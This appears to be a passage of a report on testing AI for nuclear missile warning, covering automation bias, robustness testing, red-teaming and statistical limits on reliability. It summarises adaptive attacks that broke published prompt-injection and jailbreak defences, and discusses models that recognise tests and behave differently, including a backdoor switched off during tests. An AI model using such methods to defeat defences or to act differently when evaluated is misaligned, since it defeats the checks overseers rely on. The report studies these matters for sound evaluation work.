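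There are two main reasons why h may be higher than the crew's ordinary error rate. First, a faint plume behind cloud, for example, may be hard for both software and people to recognise. Second, people tend to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it, which is called automation bias. This bias can cause an error of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert, or an error of commission, in which someone acts on a wrong alert. In missile warning, the first could lead to a missed attack and the second to a response to a false alarm.

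Obvious machine mistakes, such as the illogical missile counts of June 1980, can also make h low. A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons provides no information about h. There appears to be no public measurement of h for missile-warning crews, so the evidence comes from medicine, aviation and survey experiments.

### Cancers that the software left unmarked

In breast screening, as in missile warning, people look for rare targets among many harmless signals. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks areas of a mammogram (breast X-ray) that might show cancer. A human reader then decides whether to recall the patient for more tests.

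*Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) tested what happens when computer-aided detection (CAD) software fails. The researchers chose 60 cases, including 30 cancers. The software had correctly marked only ten of the 30 cancers. Twenty readers examined the cases with the software's marks, and 19 others without them.

| Software's output for the cancer | Missed by readers without the software | Missed by readers with the software |
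|---|---|---|
| Marked correctly | 10% | 19% |
| Marked only in the wrong place | 34% | 47% |
| Left unmarked | 54% | 79% |

Readers without the software missed far more of the cancers it had left unmarked than of those it had marked correctly. They never saw its output, so this difference reflects cancers that were hard for both the readers and the software to detect. Readers using the software missed 79% of the unmarked cancers, compared with 54% for those without it, which suggests automation bias. Six of the cancers were probably undetectable on any mammogram, but the gap is still large when they are excluded, with readers missing 67% of unmarked cancers with the software and 46% without it.

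Automation bias may not explain the whole gap. The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, and the group with the software also missed more of the correctly marked cancers, though that difference was not statistically significant. These readers may simply have been more reluctant to recall patients. An earlier trial of the same software avoided this problem because its 50 readers examined every case with and without the software. *Computer Aided Detection*, a later handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, reports that readers in that trial were less likely to notice an unmarked cancer, or to consider it malignant, when they used the software.

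The trial found no significant effect on readers' average accuracy, because gains and losses largely cancelled out. Exploratory analyses suggested that the software helped less skilled readers with easy cases but worsened the most skilled readers' performance on difficult ones. In missile warning, such gains would not make up for the losses if the difficult case were an unfamiliar attack.

Readers in the 2004 study also seemed not to notice how badly the software was performing. It had missed about 30% of cancers in the earlier trial and missed two-thirds in this one. Only ten of the 20 readers answered a questionnaire afterwards, but five of those ten found the marks more useful than before because fewer seemed distracting. A warning crew might similarly welcome fewer alerts without realising that the software had begun to filter out real missiles.

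### Does experience protect people from bad advice?

According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard clinical scale after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

When the AI suggested the correct category, radiologists at every level of experience chose it about 80% of the time. When it suggested a wrong one, inexperienced radiologists still chose the correct category 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and the most experienced 45.5%. So in this test, h was about 80%, 75% and 55%, respectively. These values do not carry over directly to clinics, let alone to missile warning, because the AI system was simulated, its suggestions were wrong unusually often, and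 choosing the wrong category does not always mean missing a cancer.

Experience also helped people resist false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. The most experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. However, each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

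These results are compatible with the harm to skilled readers' performance in the earlier trial. Experienced people may resist bad advice better, but on difficult cases they also make more correct judgements that bad advice could overturn. Radiologists can learn from patients whose cancer is later confirmed by tests, whereas no warning officer has ever seen a nuclear missile attack. A long-serving crew has learned mostly about clutter, test launches and exercises.

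### An experiment with military aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds, participants then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right or wrong.

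Participants changed their answers 23% of the time after receiving advice. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as automation bias among people who know enough about AI to trust it but not enough to recognise its limits.

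However, these figures count every changed answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants had also correctly identified an average of only 2.65 out of five aircraft during practice, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured mistakes more directly. The study gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. When AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores. h would be higher than these figures, because they leave out people whose first answer was wrong and matched the AI's advice.

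Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' better results, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets also took the test three years after the civilians, and people who choose a military academy may differ from other students in ways the adjustment did not cover. The experiment measured only errors of commission, so it does not show whether cadets would notice a missile that software had failed to report.

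### Too much trust and too little

Both too much and too little trust in machines have contributed to deaths in military operations. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) cites an analysis that attributes these shootdowns to unwarranted trust in the system's target classifications and to training that put too little emphasis on checking them. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

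An operator's total error rate therefore has two parts:

Total error = m × h + (1 − m) × r

The new term, r, is the chance that the human overrules the machine when it is right. If m is 1%, h is 50% and r is 0.2%, the total error rate is about 0.7%. If training made the crew more sceptical, so that h fell to 20% but r rose to 1%, the total would rise to about 1.2%. The crew would catch more of the machine's errors but make more mistakes overall, because the machine is usually right. Whether the change was worthwhile would depend on whether the additional mistakes were missed attacks or false alarms.

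There is some evidence that people who advise on nuclear decisions might trust machines too little. In Wehsener and colleagues' tabletop exercise, players acted as national security advisers during a crisis among four fictional countries. They had more confidence in human sources than in machine ones, though the researchers did not measure the size of the gap. The scenarios gave the players progressively more AI, from data fusion systems to systems that supported decisions and targeting.

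The players' reasons varied. Policy specialists tended to distrust systems they found hard to understand, while AI researchers questioned whether the systems were realistic. Some players argued that leaders have learned how much to doubt human intelligence but have no similar experience with algorithms. Others replied that people may overestimate the accuracy of human intelligence. Some were willing to leave the AI running during the crisis to see how well it performed, but not to act on its advice.

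Officials who express distrust of AI in a seminar might still follow it during a real attack warning. Stein describes simulator experiments in which pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, after saying beforehand that they would not.

### Operators cannot recover what they never see

An operator can catch a machine's error only if some sign of it remains visible. If a filter removes a real missile's track before it reaches the screen, h for that operator is 100%. The readers in the mammography study found 21% of the cancers that the software had left unmarked, but only because they still had the original films.

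When a crew sees only the warnings that a filter lets through, human review reduces false alarms but not the number of attacks the filter misses, because the crew never sees a launch that the filter removed.

Filtering could also change how crews judge the tracks that remain. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* notes that when AI sorts mammograms first, readers may receive a list with an unusually high share of cancers and unconsciously change how readily they call a scan abnormal. Crews using the Space Force's filter should take each remaining track somewhat more seriously, but they might adjust too much or too little.

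The system could instead keep doubtful tracks on the screen but make them less prominent. Crews could then still notice a real missile among them, although the mammography results suggest that they might treat a faint track as a safe one. Alternatively, staff could check a random sample of discarded tracks. At the rates given earlier, the filter would discard about 5,200 tracks a month, so checking 5% of them would mean about nine a day. This could reveal that the filter had begun to make frequent mistakes, but staff would have only a 5% chance of checking any particular discarded missile, and perhaps too late.

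### Little time and little practice

Stein lists time pressure, heavy workload and irreversible decisions as conditions in which people rely on quick, intuitive judgement. A warning crew with about three minutes before its first report could face all of them. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both tighter time limits and more obscured aircraft, so the result does not isolate the effect of time. More time would not necessarily solve the problem; Stein also cites an experiment in which clinicians deferred to wrong AI advice without the usual time pressure of a clinic.

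People get little practice at catching a reliable machine's mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Better software could therefore increase the share of machine errors that operators miss. If an upgrade cut the machine's error rate from 2% to 1% but raised that share from 30% to 60%, the rate of uncaught errors would stay at 0.6%.

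Automation can also erode the skills that operators need when it fails. In their chapter, Alberdi and colleagues describe a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified in industrial control rooms in 1983. Automation left operators with the critical jobs of monitoring the process and intervening in emergencies, but took away the routine work that had prepared them for those jobs. The Space Force's filter would spare crews about 5,200 decisions a month. Most of those decisions are tedious, and making fewer of them should leave crews less tired, but crews also learn from them what clutter looks like and how it differs from a missile.

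Adding more people may not help. Stein cites experiments in which teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that automation had failed to flag, and warns that each reviewer may assume someone else has checked. The warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM would also not be independent checks if both relied on the same filtered display.

### What helps people catch errors?

Explanations seem to give people only limited help in catching an AI's errors. In a randomised study of clinicians in 13 US states, described by Stein, systematically wrong AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from the clinicians' unaided level. When the AI also explained its advice, the drop was 9.1 points, and the difference between the two results was not statistically significant. The DIU's requirement that software show the reasoning behind its outputs may therefore do little to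 help a crew notice a wrong output.

General warnings have also had limited success. Alberdi and colleagues describe laboratory experiments in which participants knew that an automated aid was imperfect and that their other instruments were completely reliable. Many still followed the aid when the instruments contradicted it. This is discouraging for missile warning, where operators check a doubtful alert mainly by comparing it with other sensor data.

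Information about the machine's uncertainty can change how people respond, but it does not necessarily make them more accurate. In Kahn and colleagues' experiment, West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still undergoing testing. The description made almost no difference to the matched civilians. But the researchers had randomised whether the advice was correct, so the description gave cadets no information about its accuracy. It also applied to the adviser as a whole, whereas the DIU wants a confidence score for each alert. Such a score would help a crew catch errors only if it tended to be lower when the software was wrong.

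Training has better support. Stein reports that aviation training reduces automation bias more when operators experience deliberate automation failures than when instructors only warn them about failures, though some bias remains. For missile warning, an exercise might include a real launch that the filter discarded, a false launch with a high confidence score, and a correct alert that looked suspicious. Crews would need all three, because practicing only on the machine's mistakes could teach them to overrule it too often.

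Crews could also record their own assessment before seeing the machine's. Participants in the aircraft experiments had to do this, which might be one reason the cadets followed wrong advice much less often than the radiologists, although the tasks were too different to be sure. Recording a separate assessment would use some of the crew's three minutes.

Supervisors could insert realistic test alarms into ordinary shifts without telling the crew. People may behave differently when they know they are being tested, and the 2004 mammography paper cites a study that found only a low correlation between readers' accuracy in tests and in clinical practice. Unannounced alarms could give crews practice and make the estimate of h more realistic, at least for the kinds of error the supervisors thought to include. Nobody appears to have published measurements of how such alarms affect missile-warning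 crews.

Test alarms would also change what crews expect. With one test a month and one false attack alarm every ten years, 120 of every 121 attack alarms would be tests. A crew might reasonably assume that the next alarm was a test too, even during a real attack. Supervisors could require a full assessment of every alarm and reveal that it was a test only after the crew had finished. They would then need a dependable way to stop the test warning before it reached senior commanders, to avoid repeating the false alert of November 1979.

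## What can robustness testing and formal proof show?

Unannounced test alarms can measure how crews respond to the software's errors. Finding out which errors the software makes, and whether an adversary could cause them, requires testing the software itself. The main methods, roughly from weakest to strongest, are tests on data held back from training, simulated bad conditions, standard attacks, attacks tailored to the defence, expert red-teaming and mathematical proof, which gives the most certain results but covers the fewest situations.

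The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) concludes that traditional comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components, because their outputs are hard to predict, small changes in the input can alter those outputs, and developers revise the models quickly. A web page from the same testing office, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, describes the methods and tools for testing such systems as "still emerging".

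### Tests on held-out data

Held-out data are examples that developers keep out of training. A good score on them is evidence that the model's error rate will be about as low on new inputs from the same source, but not on inputs from a different source, such as a new satellite or a war.

Even the narrower claim fails if the test data are too similar to the training data. For instance, two satellites may each record a track of the same launch. If one track is in the training data and the other is in the test data, the model can score well by memorizing the launch. Testers can prevent this by keeping all the tracks from one launch, or one period, in the same dataset.

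Reusing a test also makes the score too high. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a filter, each of which misses 5% of real events, and tests them all on the same 83 events. If the versions make their errors independently, there is about a 25% chance that at least one of them will catch all 83. The team might choose that version and report that it missed no real events, though it would still miss 5% of them in service.

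The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets rules for operational tests of AI, deals with this problem by requiring separate datasets. Developers train the model on one, tune it on another and share a third with the testers. The testers keep a fourth to themselves, which must share no examples with the others and must include some unlike the training data. The manual explicitly covers the missile defence system. It excludes generative AI until test procedures mature, so it gives no rules for testing a language model that advises commanders.

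Withholding the fourth dataset stops developers from tuning a model to the test, but testers would still lack recordings of a nuclear attack. The manual allows synthetic data, so they could simulate an attack.

### Stress tests with simulated degradation

In a stress test, testers deliberately worsen the conditions, for example by adding noise to recorded tracks, removing a satellite, delaying the data or simulating hundreds of overlapping plumes. A pass shows that the model can tolerate these problems at the strengths tested, as the simulator represents them. It does not show that the simulator is accurate or that the model can tolerate a problem nobody simulated.

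Testers cannot try every combination of conditions. Ten conditions, such as cloud height and sun angle, with three settings each have 59,049 combinations. The Department of Defense's manual suggests combinatorial testing, which covers the interactions between conditions with far fewer tests. About 15 well-chosen tests are enough to include every pair of settings. But any three conditions have 27 combinations of settings, and 15 tests can cover at most 15 of them. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 probably needed a particular position of the satellite and the sun as well as high clouds, so tests that covered only pairs could easily have missed it.

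The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends running the system's actual software in real time for the most realistic simulations, because a simplified copy may not have the same faults. This could reveal, for example, that a burst of tracks overloads the computer. The guidebook acknowledges that its recommended methods cannot validate a simulation in conditions with no live data if the system's behaviour may change abruptly. Testers can compare a simulated launch with a real one, but they have no live data to compare with a simulated attack by 300 missiles.

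Differential testing, which the manual also mentions, does not require a known right answer. Testers give the same inputs to two similar programs and investigate every disagreement. They could compare two filters built by separate teams this way on a simulated mass attack. Agreement would be weaker evidence, since both teams might have made the same mistake.

### Standard attack suites

An attack suite is a fixed set of programs that search for adversarial examples, so unlike bad weather, it targets a model's weaknesses. RobustBench, the best-known ranking of defended image classifiers, uses a suite of four attacks called AutoAttack. RobustBench's most popular test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as "cat" and "truck". In this test, the attacks may change each pixel's colour values by up to 8/255 of their range, or about 3%.

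*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from this ranking, the newest from 2024, with ordinary models. The table shows the most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison, the best ordinary model, and an older ordinary model that RobustBench tested under attack.

| CIFAR-10 model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Most robust model | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| Best ordinary model | 99.5% | Not reported |
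| Older ordinary model | 94.78% | 0.00% |

The most robust model is much better than the older one, but it still misclassifies about a quarter of the images under attack. It also misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered images, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary model. At the robust model's 6.4% error rate, a missile-warning filter would misclassify about 416 of the Space Force's 6,500 monthly tracks, compared with about 33 at the ordinary model's rate.

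Part of this loss of accuracy comes from comparing models of different designs. Where Bunzel could compare robust and ordinary CIFAR-10 models of exactly the same design, the robust ones were about eight percentage points less accurate on average. Most of the robust models use adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks during training and teach the model to resist them. A track filter might lose less accuracy, since it uses fewer measurements and an adversary has less freedom to change them, but developers would have to measure the loss for their own filter.

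A good score in this test is evidence that these four attacks, within this size limit, rarely change the model's answer. It does not cover larger changes or other attacks. The test can still expose weak defences. In an early RobustBench ranking, from about 2020, four proposed defences had less than 2% accuracy under attack.

### Adaptive attacks

Testers design an adaptive attack using knowledge of the defence it is meant to defeat, whereas a fixed suite of attacks cannot take account of how each defence works. RobustBench explains that it does not require adaptive attacks because they take a lot of time and "cannot be standardized".

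*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models against adaptive attacks. The defences were meant to stop either prompt injection or jailbreaks, in which a user persuades a model to give harmful answers. Most were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. The researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, mainly used programs that proposed an attack, measured how well it worked and used the result to improve the next one. For most of the defences, more than 90% of the attacks succeeded.

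The defences took several approaches, and all of them failed:

- Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted text, so that the model does not lose track of it. As few as 1% of fixed attacks succeeded, compared with more than 95% of adaptive ones. The successful attacks often presented the harmful action as a necessary step towards the user's goal.
- MetaSecAlign trains the model on examples of attacks. The success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones.
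- PIGuard is a separate model that looks for suspicious text. It held up better than the three similar detectors tested, but 71% of attacks still succeeded.
- MELON runs the model again without the user's request, to check whether the untrusted text alone makes it take the same actions. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time without using any knowledge of this method and 95% of the time with full knowledge.

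These rates do not show which defence is best, because Nasr and colleagues tested the defences in different ways. The attackers also had plenty of computing power and, in many tests, detailed feedback on each attempt. Attacks succeeded much less often in later tests of whole models, such as the public competition described earlier, but those tests covered different systems and do not show that any of the 12 defences was sound.

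Passing an adaptive test supports the claim that skilled attackers with a stated amount of knowledge, time and computing power did not find a successful attack, but it does not show that none exists. Nasr and colleagues write that the most an experiment can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

The experiment tested language models, so its success rates do not apply to missile tracks. Its lesson probably does, because Nasr and colleagues describe the same pattern in earlier work on images, where researchers repeatedly defeated published defences with variants of known attacks. A real adversary would probably have less access to a missile-warning filter, but testers should still give their attackers a copy of it, because a spy might steal one. A filter that withstands attackers who know everything about it should also withstand the same attackers when they know less.

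### Expert red-teaming

A red team is a group authorised to imitate an adversary. It can use all the automated attacks above, and can also simulate bribing a technician, send false data through a maintenance port or find a combination of small faults that no attack program would test.

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of tasks, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers, counted together, succeeded every time. This compares one program with the best result from a large group, but it shows that a defence can withstand an automated attack and still fail against people.

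A red team's failure to find a weakness shows only that these people, with this access and time, did not find one. An intelligence service might spend years on the same target. Comparing the results of two separate teams can give a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws, another finds ten, and four are on both lists. The second team found a third of the first team's flaws. If it also found about a third of all flaws, there are about 30, of which the teams have found 18 and missed about 12. The real number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones.

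The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, has run two programmes on these problems. DARPA's page on the earlier one, *GARD* (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), says that existing defences worked only against particular attacks. The programme aimed to develop broader defences and a theory of why models are vulnerable. Its public products are mostly testing tools, including a virtual test platform called Armory, a software toolbox of attacks and defences, and a dataset for studying physical patches that fool object detectors. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (March 2024) reported that DARPA had passed defensive tools from GARD to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office.

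The later programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), tests whether such attacks work outside the laboratory. DARPA's page *SABER* states that nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings, so the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". The programme aims to build a model red team and have it attack autonomous ground and air vehicles that the military could deploy within one to three years.

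DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes SABER as a 24-month programme with a series of realistic exercises. Proposals were due in May 2025, so it should run until at least mid-2027. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) confirms that teams may tamper with the computer environment a model runs in. The programme excludes language models and focuses on discriminative AI, which sorts or labels inputs. A missile-warning filter is also discriminative, so SABER's methods could help test one, although the programme's vehicles have very different sensors and tasks.

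The Department of Defense's manual already requires that tests of whether a system can survive attack include data poisoning and evasion, its term for deceiving a model. The manual itself sets no minimum for the red team's skill, time or access, so a weak team could satisfy the requirement.

### Proving that small changes do not matter

Certified robustness replaces the search for attacks with a mathematical guarantee that a model's output does not change within a stated set of input changes. One widely used method is randomized smoothing, which works with almost any classifier:

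1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise to every measurement in each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ.
2. Classify every copy and take the most common label as the answer.
3. From the counts, calculate p, a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy receives that label. It must be above 50%.
4. Calculate the certified radius, R.

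R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the average below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For p = 99% it is about 2.33, so if σ is 0.5, R is about 1.16. An alteration smaller than 1.16 cannot change the answer. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each measurement.

The guarantee works because a small change to the input barely shifts the distribution of noisy copies. If an attacker changes the input by r, the probability of the original label can fall no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ converts a number of standard deviations back into a probability. This stays above 50% as long as r is less than R, so the original label remains the most common. The proof covers every attack within that radius, including those not yet invented.

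The bound p comes from a random sample, so it has a small chance of being wrong. If 688 noisy copies all receive the same label, p is at least 99% with 99.9% confidence. More noise can give a larger radius, but it can also hide details the model needs to classify the input correctly.

Suppose a filter uses 36 measurements of each track, scaled so that one unit is each measurement's normal variation. A radius of 1.16 would allow an attacker to change one measurement by almost 1.16 units, or all 36 by about 0.19 units each. This could cover ordinary sensor noise and slight tampering with the data. It would not cover the main dangers in missile warning:

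- Sun glint may change a cloud's brightness by far more than the radius allows. If the model labels the bright cloud as a missile, the certificate guarantees that it will give the same wrong label to all similar readings.
- A perfect decoy produces the same measurements as a missile. The certificate makes the label "missile" more stable, even though it is wrong.
- A new missile may have measurements unlike anything in the training data. The method can still calculate a radius for it, but the stable label might be "clutter".

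The certificate guarantees that a label is stable but is no evidence that the label is correct. It could still help a crew if a filter calculated a radius for each track and kept any track with a small one, since a slight change might have reversed the decision. For 300 tracks with 688 copies each, this would take about 206,000 classifications, which a small model could probably complete in seconds.

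### Verifying a neural network

Network verification can cover a wider range of inputs than a certificate for one input. Engineers state a property and try to prove that it holds for every input in a region. For a missile-warning filter, the property might be that the filter never discards a track that is still climbing and moving faster than two kilometres a second. A proof would cover all such tracks, including those of missiles that nobody has built yet, which makes it unusually valuable for an event with no past examples.

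A neural network consists of many simple units, called neurons, that add up weighted inputs and pass on the result. In a common design, a neuron passes on any positive total and replaces a negative one with zero. The simplest verification method calculates the lowest and highest values each neuron can take.

For example, suppose one neuron calculates a + b, another calculates a − b, and the filter's score is the first result minus the second. The filter keeps a track if its score is at least 0.7. If a is between 0.9 and 1.1 and b is between 0.4 and 0.6, the first neuron gives between 1.3 and 1.7, and the second between 0.3 and 0.7. The score is therefore at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6, but this bound is too low to prove that the filter always keeps the track.

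But the property is true, because the score always equals 2b, which cannot fall below 0.8. The simple method fails because it combines the first neuron's lowest value with the second neuron's highest, and no single input produces both. Any property that this kind of method proves is true, but it can fail to prove some properties that are also true.

Exact methods avoid this problem by considering whether each neuron passes on its total or outputs zero. Fifty neurons that could do either have about a million billion combinations. Verification programs can rule out most of these without checking each one, but the work can still grow very quickly with the size of the network. The Department of Defense's guidebook cites a 2018 tool that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons, which is orders of magnitude smaller than a large language model. Tools have improved since then,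 but they are still far from being able to prove useful properties of a leading language model. A filter that uses a few dozen features might be small enough to verify.

Formal proof has other limits besides size. Engineers can specify a speed and a direction, but they cannot fully define "missile" in terms of infrared measurements, which is why they need a trained classifier. The proof also assumes that the measurements are correct, so it would not detect a fault in the software that calculates a track's speed. The guidebook adds that most formal methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and many AI models round them heavily. A retrained network needs a new proof, which would be a particular problem with the automated retraining that the DIU favours.

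Engineers could enforce a simple property, such as keeping every fast, climbing track, with an ordinary rule outside the model instead of verifying the model itself. Verification is more useful for a property that a separate rule cannot easily enforce. For instance, engineers might want to prove that making a plume brighter never makes the filter more likely to discard it.

### Models that recognise a test

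All experimental tests assume that the model will behave in use as it did in the test. This assumption may not hold if the model can tell a test from real use. Volkswagen, for example, used ordinary software to make its diesel cars recognise an official emissions test and apply their full pollution controls only then.

Some language models have written in their reasoning that a scenario looks like a test. A model that recognises a simulated crisis might recommend restraint because it learned in training that evaluators reward restraint, and give different advice in a real crisis. Removing obvious signs of a test, such as fictional country names, would help, but testers cannot be sure they have found every sign the model uses.

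A track filter can respond to differences between simulated and real data, even though it has no concept of a test. For example, if a simulator produces noise that is slightly too regular, the filter could learn during training to apply one rule to tracks with regular noise and another to the rest. A dishonest developer could also use the regular noise to switch off a backdoor during tests.

Testers can look for such differences by training a separate classifier to distinguish test inputs from real ones. Let a be the accuracy of the best possible classifier on an equal mixture of the two. If identical inputs have the same meaning in the test and in use, the filter's error rates in the two settings can differ by at most:

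2a − 1

If the best possible classifier can tell simulated inputs from real ones with only 50% accuracy, which is no better than guessing, the filter's error rates on the two must be the same. At 55%, they could differ by up to ten percentage points, a large gap for a filter that is supposed to miss fewer than 1% of missiles. Testers cannot know that their classifier is the best possible one, so a low score is encouraging but not proof that the error rates are close. They cannot run the comparison for a nuclear attack at all, because there are no real inputs to compare with the simulated ones.

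### A test programme for a warning classifier

A realistic programme for a filter like the Space Force's would combine these methods, because each can find problems that the others miss:

1. Before testing begins, write down the conditions the filter must handle, the physical changes an attacker could make and the results that would count as a failure.
2. Have an independent team keep a sealed set of recent tracks, separated from the training data by launch and date. Use it once for each version of the filter.
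3. Run the complete software in real time on simulated degradations and mass attacks. Compare the simulated single launches with real ones, and label every other simulation as unvalidated.
4. Give skilled attackers a copy of the filter and ask them to hide a missile within the physical limits. Try their best attacks on real sensors where possible, for instance during planned missile tests.
5. Have two red teams attack the rest of the system separately, including the training data, the data links and the procedures for updates.
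6. Prove that the filter keeps every track that meets a simple rule, or enforce the rule outside the model.
7. Run the filter alongside the existing system without letting it discard anything, and investigate every track that it would have removed.
8. Repeat the relevant tests after each retraining or change of sensor.

The seventh step would be especially useful for early warning, because crews could gain experience with the filter while still seeing every track. But it would also delay the workload reduction that justified the filter.

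If the filter passed, its evaluators could justify a statement like this one, with invented numbers:

"Version 3 kept all 400 real events in a sealed set of tracks from the current satellites. It kept every missile in the listed simulations, but we have checked only the simulated single launches against real ones. Six specialists with a copy of the filter tried for four months to hide a missile within the stated physical limits and failed. Two red teams found no remaining way to corrupt the filter or its data in the time they had. If its measurements are correct, this version cannot discard a track that is moving faster than two kilometres a second and still climbing."

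The statement gives no probability that the filter would work in a nuclear attack, because none of these tests can measure it.

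## How much evidence would it take to trust AI with an event that has never occurred?

A filter that has never missed a missile may have been lucky, and the fewer missiles it has handled, the more likely this is. Statisticians can calculate how much a clean record proves, and how many real launches a filter would have to handle correctly before anyone could claim a particular miss rate.

### The rule of three

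Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who have seen no failures can look for the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

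Under the rule of three, testers who see no failures in n trials say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 3/n, because if the rate were higher, a run with no failures would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. The probability that the rate is below 3/n is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the testers had reason to believe before the test.

The Space Force's filter missed none of the real events in its study. The monthly traffic suggests there were about 83 of them, in which case the rule of three puts the upper limit on the miss rate at about 3.6%, or one missile in 28. The study does not report this limit. It is calculated here from an estimated count, because Sodders does not give the actual mix of real events and false tracks. The 80% cut in false tracks is much more certain, because with nearly 100,000 false tracks, chance alone would shift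 that figure by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

The table shows how many real launches a filter would have to handle without a miss to support stronger claims. The times assume about 65 real events a year, the rate that Sodders's figures imply.

| Miss rate to rule out | Real launches with no misses | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 11 months |
| 1% | 300 | Nearly 5 years |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 46 years |
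| 0.01% (one in 10,000) | 30,000 | About 460 years |

If the system missed one launch, the last requirement would rise to about 47,000 launches. Old recordings could shorten the wait, but only if they came from similar sensors.

The launches may also not be independent. Suppose the 83 events involved only ten types of missile, and the filter either recognised every launch of a type or missed them all. The study would then contain only ten independent trials, and the upper limit on the share of missile types the filter misses would be about 26%.

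For false alarms, testers can count years of operation instead of launches. No American alarm led to a missile attack conference in the eighteen months to June 1980, but that record shows only that the rate of such alarms was below about two a year. The illustrative system described earlier would have to run for 30 years without a false attack alarm to support its rate of one every ten years.

No early warning system has faced a real nuclear attack, so the number of trials, n, is zero. With no trials, the chance of seeing no failures is 100% whatever the system's failure rate, so the record can't rule out any failure rate, even that of a system that would miss every attack.

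### Why testing cannot establish extreme reliability

Engineers faced this problem long before machine learning. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this requirement would fail about once in ten billion hours. They calculated that testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

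In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion using Bayes' rule. If an observer with no prior opinion about a program watches it run for a time t without failing, the observer should give it an even chance of running for another t before its first failure. Ten years without a failure would therefore justify only an even chance of ten more.

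Finding and fixing faults does not remove this limit. Littlewood and Strigini examined test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, and the rest take longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

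Showing that self-driving cars are safe is a milder version of this problem. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. A large fleet in public use would eventually supply this data because fatal crashes do happen, but a warning system could operate for decades without encountering a nuclear attack.

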